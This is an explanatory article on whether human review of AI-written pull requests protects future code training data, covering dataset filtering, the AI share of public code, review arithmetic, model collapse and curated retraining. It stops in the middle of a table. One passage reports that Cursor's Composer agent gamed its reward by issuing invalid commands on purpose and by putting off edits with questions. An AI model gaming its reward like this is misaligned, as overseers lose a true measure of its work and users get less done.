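# Can human code review keep AI-generated contributions from degrading future training data?

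## How reviewed code becomes training data

Large language models learn to write software mostly from published code. Much of that code is on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, where each project keeps its files and their change history in a repository. Developers now use language models to write many of those changes, through chat assistants, autocomplete tools and coding agents (programs that let a model read a project's files, edit them and run commands largely on its own). A new model trained on recent public code therefore learns partly from the output of older models. Such a model is a *successor model*, and a cycle in which each generation trains on the previous generation's output is *recursive training*.

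A person often decides whether AI-generated code enters a public repository. In shared projects, a proposed change usually takes the form of a *pull request*, which other developers can examine before one of them *merges* it into the project's main code. The *human acceptance gate* is the point where a developer decides whether to merge the change. Reviewers want to keep bugs out of their own project, and few of them think about training data, but their decisions determine which proposed changes a later model is likely to learn from.

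### One change, from prompt to merge

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let a web shop's customers search their orders by date. The first chance to remove a defect comes before anyone else sees the code. The agent can run the code and fix what fails, or it can do a *self-review*, rereading and judging its own work. The developer can also read the code and discard it. A pull request is *agent-authored* if the agent both writes and opens it, whether or not a person checks it first.

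Opening the request often starts automatic checks. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) lists compilation, tests, static analysis (a scan for known faulty patterns) and human review as checks that a change may face. Compiling and running the code are *execution checks*. They always reject code that does not compile or that breaks a behaviour covered by a test. But if the new search leaves out orders from the last day of the range, and no test covers that day, the change passes.

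A human reviewer may notice the missing day, ask why the search ignores time zones, or see that the shop already has a function for this. Reviewers' performance can be described by the *detection rate*, d, which is the share of defective changes they catch, and the *false rejection rate*, f, which is the share of sound changes they reject. If 20 of 100 proposed changes are defective, d is 50%, and f is 10%, reviewers merge 10 defective changes and 72 sound ones, so the defective share falls from 20% to about 12%. Both rates can vary, because attention can fall as the amount of code grows (*review fatigue*), people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (*automation bias*), and some agent-authored requests get no human review.

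Song and colleagues put the same idea in general form. Let p(c | x) be the probability that a model writes program c for task x, and r(x, c) the probability that the gate accepts it. The accepted code then contains c in proportion to p(c | x) · r(x, c). A gate that accepts good and bad programs equally often changes only the volume of code. The formula leaves out the corrections that real reviewers ask for. A reviewer who gets the missing day put back replaces a worse program in the pool with a better one.

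After the defect is merged, customers complain, somebody files a bug report, and a later commit (a recorded change) repairs the search. Whether the repair helps the successor model depends on when the dataset builders copy the repository and whether they take its current state or its whole history.

### What a code dataset keeps

Most companies do not publish their training data, so the best view of this step comes from The Stack, a series of open code datasets. *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how BigCode, a collaboration that ServiceNow and Hugging Face steward, built the second version. BigCode started from the 2023 archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that collects public source code, and took the latest revision of each GitHub repository's main branch. This normally leaves out unmerged pull requests, which stay on a side branch or in somebody's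 private copy. It also means that code put straight onto the main branch enters the dataset even if it never went through a pull request.

The next step filters files by licence. Repository-level licence information was missing for 96.93% of repositories, so the team ran ScanCode, a licence detector, on individual files. They kept files with permissive licences or no licence, and dropped those with commercial or copyleft licences (copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms). This filter doesn't select for code quality and can even work against it. It drops projects like the Linux kernel, which has a copyleft licence and a long-established review process, but keeps unlicensed homework exercises.

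The quality filters check surface features of each file. The team removed files with more than 100,000 lines, files with very long lines (in most languages), files with less than 25% alphabetic characters, and files full of encoded data. They also removed files with a phrase such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines. That rule catches the output of build tools, but it misses a language model's code unless someone has labelled it with such a phrase. Fifteen volunteers also reviewed about 1,000 file extensions and excluded 130. None of these filters runs the code, and the faulty date search would pass all of them.

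The successor dataset appeared in 2026. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the full corpus holds 113.7 terabytes from 224 million GitHub repositories. The company crawled GitHub directly, finishing on 7 August 2025, and took one snapshot of each default branch without its history. The training subset holds 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories, or about 4.9 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). Filtering and removing duplicates therefore cut about 86% of the volume but kept some code from more than three quarters of the repositories.

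The pipeline first stores identical files as a single copy. It then finds near-duplicates by reducing each file to a short signature, using the signatures to estimate how many five-token sequences two files share, and grouping files whose estimated overlap is at least 70%. From each group, the training subset keeps the file whose repository has the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Ties go to the repository with more forks, then to a permissive licence, then to the oldest repository. This limits the damage when a thousand projects copy the same flawed helper file, because the file appears only once in the training subset. But if only one of two copies contains a correction, the pipeline keeps the one from the repository with more stars, and nobody checks which one works.

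The Stack is typical in this. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes language identification, licence and metadata screening, removal of generated or sensitive content, and near-duplicate removal as common practice for code corpora. Some builders also use a crude measure of popularity. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports crawling only repositories with at least 10 stars, discarding low-quality files with a lightweight model, and then adding synthetic code (code generated for training).

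A defect that survives all this can still lose its influence during training. Developers can give suspect data less weight, or later train the model on tasks that reward only working code. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, treats data curation as one layer of quality control, alongside controls on the model and on how people use it.

### How much of the data met the gate

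The Stack v3 does not record whether anyone reviewed a piece of code, whether it arrived through a merged pull request, or whether an AI system wrote it. For each repository, Hugging Face gives the number of commits, stars, forks, open issues and open pull requests, the creation date, and whether it is a fork or belongs to an organisation. For each file, it gives a path, timestamp, language and licence. The count of open pull requests is the closest to a record of review, but it leaves out requests that reviewers had already accepted or refused by the day of the crawl. The full corpus also flags generated files, meaning the output of build tools, but Hugging Face warns that the flag may be unreliable. Each snapshot includes its commit identifier, so a researcher could look up on GitHub how the code got there, one repository at a time.

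Much of this code almost certainly never passed review. The examples at the top of the dataset's page include a navigation-bar exercise with five commits and a music survey with eight. Neither has any stars, forks or open pull requests. People who build such projects alone have nobody to review their code. GitHub's totals also support this. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives 17.9 billion pushes (uploads of commits) and 1.3 billion merged pull requests for the year to the end of September 2026, about 14 pushes per merge. The ratio is only suggestive, because a developer may push several times to one pull request before it merges.

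However good the reviewers are, human review can improve only the part of a training set that they see, and nobody seems to have measured how large that part is for a large training set. In a hypothetical dataset, suppose that a third of the files passed review, that review halved the defects in them, and that reviewed and unreviewed files started out equally bad. The whole dataset would then have about a sixth fewer defects than it would without review.

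### Histories, discussions and keystrokes

Successor models can learn from snapshots of code during pretraining, the broad first stage of training, but some datasets also include the code's history. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) distinguishes snapshot collections from *full-file histories*, in which every past version of a file is a training document, and from *edit collections*, which teach the change itself. CommitPack, an edit collection, covers 57.7 million commits and stores each edited file as it was before and after the commit. A model trained on such data can learn how to fix a bug from the commit that repaired the date search, but the data also includes the commit that introduced the bug, which looks like any other improvement.

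Full repository histories are highly repetitive. In a random sample of 306 active repositories, Chopra found that a typical history held the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. Running BigCode's duplicate-removal script across versions cut this to about two copies, but kept the current version of only 40–52% of files, because the script ignores dates when choosing which version to keep. Sorting the versions newest first raised that to 94%. A team that trains on deduplicated histories can therefore lose a correction that reviewers had already merged. Chopra also traced real bug fixes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of GitHub issues, and found each fix in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. An unnoticed defect should persist in the same way, so training on the full history would repeat it many times.

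Pull-request discussions are the most direct record of human judgement. For StarCoder2, the model family trained on The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues collected GitHub's log of pull requests, reviews and review comments and matched it with the code. A model trained on this material can learn what reviewers object to and how authors respond. The Stack v3 leaves out pull requests, but other teams still use them. The training mix in *OctoLong* (2026) includes about 2.3 million samples of GitHub issue reports and pull-request discussions.

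The third route is through the coding tools themselves. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April 2026 it would train models on interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ tiers of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless users opt out. It may collect prompts, the code around the cursor, ratings, and the suggestions that a user accepted or modified. It excludes Copilot Business and Enterprise customers and repositories that enterprises own. It does not use private repositories "at rest" for training, but it can train on code from a private repository that Copilot processes while someone is working.

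Accepting a Copilot suggestion is a much weaker check than approving code in review. The person who accepts the suggestion also requested it, nobody else reviews it at that point, and the code may be deleted an hour later. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several languages. Users therefore accept more suggestions from the newer models, which could mean that the code is better or only that users find it more appealing.

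### How much public code AI writes

The most careful measurement covers the period up to the end of 2024. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell human-written from AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). Their human examples were functions from 2018, before capable code models existed, and some later benchmark solutions. To get matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair therefore did nearly the same job and differed mainly in whether a human or a model wrote them.

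No such classifier is right every time, so the researchers corrected the totals. They measured on known examples how often it flags AI code (the true positive rate) and how often it wrongly flags human code (the false positive rate), and then computed

AI share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In a made-up example, if the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and 5% of human-written ones, a sample in which it flags 30% of functions would have an AI share of 25/85, or about 29%.

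In the version published in *Science*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to open-source projects on GitHub at the end of 2024. The share was 23–24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. The classifier used to detect AI-written code had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it did somewhat worse on code from models released after the data collection ended. The estimate covers only Python functions that a commit had created or largely rewritten. The researchers also estimate that people new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced, so AI-written code may be especially common in the small personal projects that review does not reach.

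Later studies mostly count the traces that agents leave, so they miss code whose author removed the trace or pasted the code from a chat window. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026 among the projects it tracked for that period. These shares are best read as lower bounds, and the fact that they are far below 29% does not mean that AI use fell. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that adoption in new projects was more than twice as high as in their previous sample, and they saw strong signs that they were still missing some of it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that the earlier work covered more than 120,000 repositories and put adoption at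 22.20–28.66% in February 2026. A project counts as an adopter even if people still write most of its code.

The newest figures come from GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). According to EconoTimes, more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, or 110 million, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub can count activity on its own platform better than any outsider, but it also sells one of the agents. The figure counts pull requests when they are opened, so it includes drafts that reviewers reject or rewrite as well as those they merge unchanged.

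Statements by executives are even weaker evidence. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites two. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic spoke of "70, 80, 90 percent" in September 2025. Neither figure comes with a published method, and most of that code is presumably private, so it would not enter a public crawl.

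The Stack v3's crawl ended in August 2025, before most of this growth. A crawl made today would contain far more AI-written code, with no label to identify it.

### What it means for a model to degrade

People who worry that AI-written code will degrade future models mean at least three things by "degrade". The first is that later models will write code with more defects. In an example from He et al., a model trained on code that calls `urllib2`, a library absent from current versions of Python, calls it in new programs, which then fail. He et al. distinguish such direct copying from indirect effects, where duplicates or a lopsided mix of languages distort what the model learns overall.

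A second meaning is loss of variety. The successor reuses the same few designs and libraries, and unusual solutions disappear from its output, even when every program it writes is correct. This loss is one part of *model collapse*, a term that authors define in different ways. The third meaning is lower benchmark scores. Song and colleagues, for instance, use HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems on which a model's score is the share of its programs that pass the tests.

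Defects, variety and test scores need not move together. A program with a security hole can pass every functional test, so defects can rise while scores hold steady. A model that has settled on one correct answer to each problem has lost variety and may score higher as a result. Scores can also rise between generations because the developer used more computing power or better methods, which can hide the harm done by worse data. A fair test compares a successor with the same model trained on cleaner code, but outsiders can seldom do this without knowing where the code came from. He and colleagues name provenance, the record of where data came from, as an open research need.

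There are three main views of how human review affects models later trained on the merged code. The first is that people already reject or fix enough bad AI code to make what they merge good training data. The second is that later models learn and reproduce the defects people miss, so defects accumulate with each generation. The third is that review matters less than other safeguards, such as execution checks, careful data selection and a continuing supply of human-written code.

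## The view that human acceptance is a good enough filter

People who take this view claim that reviewers reject bad changes more often than good ones, and that this is enough even if reviewers don't catch most bad code. If this view is right, merged code is better than the code AI systems proposed, and a successor model learns from a better mix than its predecessor produced.

### The effect of one pass

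Suppose that a share s of proposed changes is defective. With detection rate d and false rejection rate f, the defective changes that reviewers merge make up s(1 − d) of all proposals, and the sound ones make up (1 − s)(1 − f). Dividing the defective part by the sound part gives the odds that a merged change is defective:

odds after review = s/(1 − s) × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

The term s/(1 − s) is the odds before review, so one pass multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f). That factor is below 1 whenever d is larger than f. For 100 proposed changes, 30 of them defective, the formula gives these results:

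| Detection rate (d) | False rejection rate (f) | Defective changes merged | Sound changes merged | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 15 | 63 | 19% |
| 21% | 10% | 23.7 | 63 | 27% |
| 10% | 10% | 27 | 63 | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 15 | 49 | 23% |

When reviewers reject defective and sound changes at the same rate (d = f), the defective share stays at 30%. Rejecting more changes does not by itself improve the pool. If reviewers catch half the defects, the accepted pool has a higher defective share when they also reject 30% of the sound changes than when they reject 10%. How much review helps depends heavily on whether real reviewers catch closer to 50% or 21% of defects, which has to be measured.

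This formula also leaves out corrections, so it somewhat understates the benefit of review. If contributors fix and resubmit 10 of the 15 caught changes, the project merges 15 defective changes and 73 sound ones, and the defective share falls to 17%. On the other hand, the formula counts all defects equally. Reviewers who catch every misleading variable name but miss every security hole could have a high d and still let through the most serious defects.

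### Why reviewers should favour sound code

One reason to expect d to exceed f is that maintainers (the people who run a project and decide what goes into it) have to deal with the consequences of what they merge. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* argues from this responsibility that a human should make the merge decision. Coding agents still submit their work through pull requests, and in GitHub's view the developer who clicks "Merge" is responsible for the result, whether a person or an AI wrote it. For example, that developer gets the complaints if the date search leaves out a day.

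GitHub also argues that some decisions depend on what a project is for. A language model can set out the trade-offs of splitting a service in two or storing data locally, but somebody has to choose an option in light of the organisation's goals, or decide not to build the feature at all. If that is right, a merge shows that a person who knows the project thought the change was worth having, which a test suite can't show.

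GitHub's evidence is thin. Developers said in its interviews that they examine AI-written changes as closely as their colleagues' changes, but these are self-reports, and GitHub sells the coding assistant in question. The article also dates from about 2025 and predicts that models will soon understand more of a product's context, so the argument based on reviewers' responsibility will probably hold up longer than the one based on their skill. But responsibility for bugs only gives maintainers a reason to look for them and doesn't ensure that they find them.

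There is better evidence that maintainers reject a lot of poor AI code. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests with titles or labels such as "slop" or "AI spam". Removing 173 false matches left 1,786 requests from 76 projects. Of these, 11 were merged, 27 were still open, and 1,748 (97.9%) were closed without a merge, half of them within about six hours. Two projects, Hugging Face's transformers library and the Python library click, supplied about 42% of the sample, but the share closed without a merge is still 96.5% when they are excluded. For comparison, Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 291 projects from before AI coding tools, in which maintainers merged about 85% of pull requests.

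The maintainers' reasons for rejection show that review removes more than bugs. They called 122 of the changes nonsensical and 92 pointless, and 76 duplicated another open request. Many of these would pass every test, so an execution check would let them into the training pool. Maintainers said that 64 requests contained an incorrect fix and 42 failed to build. But they also rejected 141 for breaking the project's AI policy and 117 because they looked AI-generated, and they gave no reason for rejecting 439. Some of that code may have been sound, and rejecting sound code adds to f.

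None of this gives a detection rate, because the flagged requests are the ones maintainers had already caught. Maintainers often apply the label while rejecting a request, so selecting by label nearly guarantees a rejection rate around 98%. If maintainers had merged another 1,748 equally poor requests without noticing anything wrong, d would be about 50%, and this dataset would look the same. Raskin and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many such requests their search missed. The study does make it hard to believe that maintainers merge whatever an agent sends them.

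### Several generations of selection

Now suppose that a successor model copies the accepted code exactly, so that it writes defective code as often as defects occur in the merged pool. Reviewers then filter its output, a third model copies what they accept, and so on. Each generation multiplies the odds by the same factor, and after n generations they are

initial odds × [(1 − d)/(1 − f)]ⁿ

If reviewers reject 50% of defective contributions (d) and 10% of sound ones (f), the defective share falls from 30% to 19%, 12%, 7%, 4% and 2% over five generations. With d = 21%, it still falls every generation, but only to 18% after five. The most attractive part of the view is that even mediocre review would eventually clean up the data.

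Exact copying is an idealisation, because training adds errors of its own. The calculation also assumes that d stays the same, which is doubtful even with perfect copying. Suppose that half of the defects are obvious and reviewers catch all of them, while the other half are subtle and reviewers catch none. In the first round d is 50% and the defective share drops to 19%, as before. All the remaining defects are subtle, so in the second round d is zero. Reviewers still reject 10% of the sound code, which raises the defective share to 21%. Repeated review can only remove the kinds of defect that reviewers can sometimes catch.

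There is a proof that an imperfect filter can be enough, though in a much simpler setting than code. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues consider data points that belong to one of two categories. An AI model labels the points and gets a share p of them wrong. A filter keeps correctly labelled points with probability φ and wrongly labelled ones with probability ψ, and a new classifier learns from whatever is left. In the terms of code review, φ is 1 − f and ψ is 1 − d, so ψ/φ is the factor in the one-pass formula. With unlimited data, the new classifier matches the best possible one if

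p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is above that threshold. This is the same as requiring that errors make up less than half of the data after filtering. With d = 50% and f = 10%, the labelling model could be wrong up to 64% of the time. With d = 21%, the limit is 53%.

These generous limits come from the two-category set-up. A classifier gives one answer for each point, so with enough data the more common label wins and the errors cancel out. Even with no filter the threshold is 50%, so a 30% error rate would do no harm. But a code model generates programs from the whole range it has learned, and if a fifth of its examples contain a particular flaw, it may well write that flaw a fifth of the time.

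Feng and colleagues' experiments are more helpful to the view, because they support its premise that judging is easier than producing. They trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the model rated most likely was that accurate for only 19.2%. The model often produced a good answer that only an outside judge could pick out. In a second task, summarising news with the language model Llama 2, the newer and stronger Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2 at selecting among Llama 2's summaries, so skill at writing does not guarantee skill at choosing.

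*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that converges to an optimal language model even if almost all the non-synthetic training data is poor. It works by concentrating labelling effort on the hardest examples. Maintainers review whatever arrives, so this result is better evidence of what a deliberate filter could do than of what existing code review does.

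### What selection by preference optimises

The most general mathematical support for this view comes from work on image generation. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from what people liked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when this kind of training is repeated over many generations of models.

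In their model, the current generator produces K candidates, x₁ to x_K. Each output x has a *reward* r(x), a number for how much people like it, and a person picks candidate x_k with probability

e^r(x_k) / [e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)]

The next model trains on the outputs people chose. In a hypothetical coding version with K = 2, people choose between two programs at a time and prefer a sound one to a flawed one 80% of the time. If the first model writes flawed programs 30% of the time, the second does so 17% of the time, and the third 9%.

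Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r goes up in each generation by at least

(K − 1)/K × Var(e^r)/e^r*

where Var is the variance (a measure of how much the outputs differ in appeal) and r* is the highest reward within the first model's reach. As long as some outputs are more popular than others, the average improves. In the limit every output has the maximum reward.

A pull request is normally accepted or rejected on its own instead of competing with K − 1 rivals, but similar arithmetic applies. If a(c) is the probability that reviewers accept program c, and each successor copies the accepted code, the average acceptance rate rises each generation by Var(a) divided by the previous average. In the example with d = 50% and f = 10%, it rises from 78% to 82% in one generation.

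The proof depends on strong assumptions. People's preferences must stay fixed from one generation to the next, one reward function must describe everybody, and each new model must reproduce the selected outputs perfectly. The first model must also be able to produce outputs at or arbitrarily near the top reward, because selection can only increase the share of good solutions that the model can already produce.

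This improvement reduces variety. When a model trains only on selected outputs, everything below the maximum reward eventually disappears. Ferbach and colleagues tested this with a model that generates small photographs in ten categories, using an automatic classifier in place of people. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When they used the classifier to favour aeroplanes, the model eventually produced almost nothing else. Some categories also crowded out others when they favoured images that the classifier could label with confidence, whatever the category.

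In the same experiment, mixing in two real images for every selected one kept the categories roughly balanced, while the reward rose and then levelled off. The corresponding theorem limits how far the model can drift from the original data, provided that selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training mix, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, the limit holds if selected outputs are less than a quarter of the mix.

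Variety may also survive because people disagree. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) alternate between two preferences, with the first deciding a share q of the selections. If outputs that satisfy one preference score poorly on the other, the model settles on a mixture in which about a share q of its output satisfies the first. Open-source projects disagree about style, libraries and design, so public code could keep more variety than Ferbach's model predicts. But if they all prefer the same popular library, disagreement about other things will not keep its rivals from disappearing.

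A more serious problem for the view is that reviewers may prefer a program that is incorrect. The reward in these proofs is whatever the people selecting like. If reviewers like short, tidy, conventional code, later models will write more of it. But those models will write more correct code only to the extent that reviewers can tell correct code from incorrect code, and a search that drops the last day of a date range can look as tidy as one that includes it.

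Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a judge who only answers yes or no, which is closer to a merge decision. They prove, for linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data), that a model repeatedly retrained on approved data converges to the judge's beliefs. A stricter judge gets it there faster but does not change where it ends up. If the judge is slightly biased, the model improves at first, then stops improving and may get worse.

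Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how much a good judge can help. A generator trained on only 500 real images improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining until it scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000. The judge had learned from 60,000 real images, which supplied the knowledge the generator lacked. With weaker judges, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. For code, this suggests that successor models can learn from reviewers as long as reviewers have knowledge that the models lack.

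Two further results limit how far Ferbach's theorem applies to public repositories, which mix output from many companies' models and have some reviewers who act in bad faith. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train partly on each other's output. They find that under some conditions, more human selection makes a model match its users' preferences less well in the long run. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines curators who deliberately pick bad outputs, and reports that adding a limited amount of real data does not repair the damage.

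### Training directly on acceptance

Ferbach and colleagues also show that repeated selection from very many candidates is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Some companies train models directly on whether people accept their output, without waiting for accepted code to reach public repositories.

The clearest account comes from the makers of Cursor, a code editor that by the end of November 2026 had the name Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Its Tab model predicts a developer's next edit, and the developer presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives the company a huge record of what people accept and reject.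 In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other parts of the code. The company puts each new version in front of users and collects fresh data within two hours, because the method needs reactions to the current model.

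Cursor released the resulting model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. This shows that acceptance carries a usable signal. But if both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain seems to have come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, and neither figure measures whether the accepted code had fewer bugs.

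Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent, using signals somewhat closer to a merge. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Whether an edit stays in the codebase is a better test of its quality than whether a user pressed a key to accept it, but edits with unnoticed bugs stay too.

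Composer also learned to raise its score without writing better code. The company had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer began issuing them on purpose to avoid the penalty on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it lost no points for code it had not written. The engineers fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures. They noticed the second when the agent made fewer and fewer edits, and they changed the reward. They could make these fixes because one company controlled the reward and was watching the results. With merged code, thousands of maintainers set the reward without meaning to, and nobody can adjust it.

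## The view that missed defects build up across model generations

People who take this view agree that reviewers reject bad code more often than good code, but they think this isn't enough to keep training data from degrading. A successor model makes mistakes that were not in its training data, so reviewers have to catch new defects as well as those they missed before. The calculation in which even mediocre review eventually cleans up the data assumes that models copy accepted code exactly, which no real model does.

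### How copying loses patterns and adds errors

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the best-known account of the problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, models lose the rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety.

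Rare cases disappear because every dataset is finite. Suppose that each model trains on 1,000 functions that search a shop's orders by date. In the original data, 998 of them check every order in turn, and two use a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. Both patterns are correct, but the binary search is faster. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly uses a binary search 0.2% of the time. When it writes 1,000 functions for the next dataset, the expected number of binary searches is still two, but the probability that there are none is

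(1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 13.5%

If chance produces five instead, the next model uses the pattern more often than the last one did. If it produces none, the next model has no examples to learn from, and the pattern is lost. Chance can later reverse a gain but not a loss, so the pattern nearly always disappears in the end. Shumailov and colleagues show that the probability of this is one minus the pattern's original share, or 99.8% here.

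Recursive training may take a long time to erase a pattern. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derive formulas for how long an item survives. The formulas imply that a pattern with two examples in the original data has about a 54% chance of disappearing within five generations and 71% within ten. With 20 examples, the chance within ten generations is 3%. The time to forget a pattern grows roughly in proportion to how often it first appeared, so unusual solutions are at much greater risk than common ones.

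Models also fit their data imperfectly, either because they are too simple to represent it or because training doesn't find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting one bell curve to data that came from two. The single curve can put a lot of probability in the gap between the two peaks, where there is little data. A code model can make a similar mistake by blending two correct patterns. For example, a function can include the last day of a date range by accepting every order placed before the following midnight, or by ignoring the time of day and accepting dates up to and including the last day. A function that mixes the two, keeping the time of day but accepting orders "up to" the last date, may stop at the midnight when that day begins and miss almost all of that day's orders.

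If reviewers merge the blended function, the next model learns it like any other pattern. That model then adds its own sampling and fitting errors, and its output moves further from the original code.

Shumailov and colleagues observed both effects in OPT-125m, a small language model. They fine-tuned (trained further) each generation on text from the previous one. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original data.

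Nobody selected the better outputs in these experiments, so they show the errors that review has to counteract but don't test whether it can. The mathematical results also assume that each dataset comes entirely from the newest model. The original article misstated this condition, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected it in *Author Correction*.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how much of the loss comes from sampling alone. Simple models that predict each word from the previous two lost about four in five of the rare words in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* over twelve generations, almost exactly as the sampling calculation predicted. The calculation was less accurate for OPT-125m, which kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations instead of the predicted 33%. This is probably because every generation started from the same pretrained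 model, which had already learned many of those words. Commercial models that carry over knowledge from outside the training loop should also lose rare patterns more slowly than the calculation predicts.

Even data copied without error can become wrong when the world changes. Le trained models on the home cities of 2,000 fictional people and had 40% of them move between generations. When 30% of the data was up to date, models that built on the previous generation's weights (its learned parameters) named a former city for 21% of the people, compared with at most 3% when all the data was up to date. Code that calls a library function goes out of date in the same way when a new version of the library removes that function. Reviewers can't catch this defect when they merge the code, because it still works at that point.

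### Do models repeat the bugs they have seen?

The view also depends on models reproducing the defects that reviewers miss. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, each paired with the developers' later fix. They checked whether the buggy and fixed versions appeared in The Stack v2, then had models trained on that dataset complete the code. The models wrote the buggy line far more often than the fixed one, and more often still if the bug had been in their training data. Having the fix in the training data helped only slightly.

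The same study also has evidence against the view. When only one version was in the training data, that version was more often the fix. Some measures of the probability the models gave each version also favoured the fix, regardless of what was in their training data. The models may therefore encode some information about the correct line that they don't use when they write code.

A bug can stay in the training data after it is fixed if the data contains an outdated copy of the file. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 are copies with a newer version available, and that about 17% of those newer versions are bug fixes. If so, roughly 3% of the files lack a fix that already existed.

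Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code that came before 546 known bugs and examined the next line each wrote. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o 83% were. The models may not have memorised these bugs, since the same lines may be easy for both programmers and models to get wrong. All the models in the two studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Experiments that train models on generated code test more directly whether models inherit defects.

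### When new defects balance the ones reviewers catch

The one-pass formula for review can be extended to include copying errors. Let x be the defective share of the code that a model proposes, and suppose that reviewers never reject sound code (f = 0). They reject a share dx of all proposals, so the defective share of what they merge is (1 − d)x/(1 − dx). Now suppose that the successor reproduces those defects and also spoils a share e of the sound code. The defective share of its own proposals is

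x′ = e + (1 − e)(1 − d)x/(1 − dx)

Over many generations, x settles at e/d if d is greater than e, and otherwise approaches 100%. The reason is easier to see in terms of the odds that a proposal is defective, x/(1 − x), which change as follows:

new odds = [(1 − d) × old odds + e]/(1 − e)

Review lowers the odds of a defect by multiplying them by 1 − d, while training raises them by dividing them by 1 − e and adding some new defects. If d is greater than e, the two effects balance when the defective share is e/d. Otherwise, the odds keep growing.

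With e = 5%, the formula gives these defective shares for a first model that writes defective code 5% or 30% of the time:

| Detection rate (d) | After five generations, starting at 5% | After five generations, starting at 30% | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 21% | 17% | 26% | 24% |
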